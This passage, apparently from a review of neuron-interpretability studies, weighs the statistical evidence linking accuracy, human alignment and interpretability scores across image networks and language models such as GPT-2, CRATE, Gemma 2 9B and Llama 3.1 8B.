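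The last two conclusions are more similar than they sound. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average MIS across the 835 networks is −0.54 in the plot and −0.5 in the text. The correlation between accuracy and the click score across the six transformers is −0.48. Only the first correlation is statistically significant, mainly because the second covers just six models.

With six models, a correlation must exceed 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. The 95% interval around −0.48 runs from about −0.93 to 0.54, so the data are compatible with a strong negative correlation, no correlation or a moderate positive one. If the true correlation were −0.54, a study of six models would detect it less than one time in five, and a study of nine about one time in three (own calculations, using Fisher's approximation).

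The same caution applies to the positive findings. Colin and colleagues report that models score higher if they group images into broad categories as people do. On THINGS, a collection of human similarity judgements, this alignment correlates with the click score at 0.84 (95% interval about 0.09 to 0.98, own calculation). On a second dataset, the correlation is 0.71 and not significant. Alignment with finer similarity judgements, such as those between two species of butterfly, shows no significant relation to the score. Locality is more strongly linked to interpretability, but Colin and colleagues acknowledge that in only six models it may go together with coarse alignment, and the study can't separate the two.

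Some networks are both accurate and interpretable, despite the negative correlation between accuracy and MIS. Zimmermann and colleagues list the networks that no other network beats on both measures. A ResNet-50 with group normalisation reaches 81.2% accuracy and an MIS of 0.901, which makes it 12 points more accurate than GoogLeNet with an MIS only 0.007 lower. Accuracy accounts for about 29% of the variation in average MIS (own calculation), though the many related networks in the sample make that figure less certain. Two MIS values in the list appear to be misprints. One is 0.985, which would put that network far above GoogLeNet, and the other is 0.39, which is below chance.

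Changing one component at a time gives better evidence about cause. Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to an AlexNet without changing the width or number of its convolutional layers. Accuracy rose slightly, from about 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell significantly.

### Comparisons of language models

Researchers have also compared the neurons of language models, but on a much smaller scale than for the 835 image networks, partly because of cost. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), for example, scores every neuron of a model that learns to switch off most of its own units, but covers only one such model because of limits on money and time.

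*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) compares GPT-2 with CRATE, a transformer whose design builds sparse activations into each layer. The paper tests both models at several sizes using OpenAI's simulation test. CRATE scores higher on average, and its scores vary less from layer to layer. The largest gain, 103%, is for six-layer models tested only on randomly chosen passages.

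That percentage is hard to interpret without the underlying scores, because a rise in correlation from 0.04 to 0.08 is a gain of 100%, and so is a rise from 0.4 to 0.8. The paper also draws its variance bars at a tenth of their real size, so the plotted results look more certain than they are. The choice between unit and layer averages matters less here. The feedforward layers of a standard transformer all have the same width, so the two averages are equal if the experimenter scores the same share of neurons in every layer (own argument).

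*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives neuron scores for two models of similar size, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The scores come from the detection test and from fuzzing, in which the judge checks marked tokens instead of whole passages. The table shows medians, with interquartile ranges in brackets.

| Neurons | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
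| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 | 0.62 (0.54 to 0.70) | 0.59 (0.53 to 0.64) |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 | 0.59 (0.53 to 0.65) | 0.57 (0.52 to 0.62) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 | 0.55 (0.51 to 0.62) | 0.53 (0.50 to 0.59) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 | 0.54 (0.49 to 0.60) | 0.53 (0.50 to 0.57) |

"Top 32" presumably means that only the 32 most active neurons count as active at each token. Gemma scores highest in every row, but the ranges overlap heavily and all the medians are close to 0.5, the score expected from random guessing when half the examples are correct. Changing the cut-off from 32 to 256 lowers Gemma's fuzzing score by 0.03, almost half of its 0.07 lead over Llama.

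A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote and judged the descriptions. Llama 3.1 8B comes from the same family but didn't get the higher score of the two models. The judge's size has a clearer effect, since the same descriptions score higher with a larger judge. Neuron scores from two papers with different judges therefore can't rank two language models, even if both papers use the same test.
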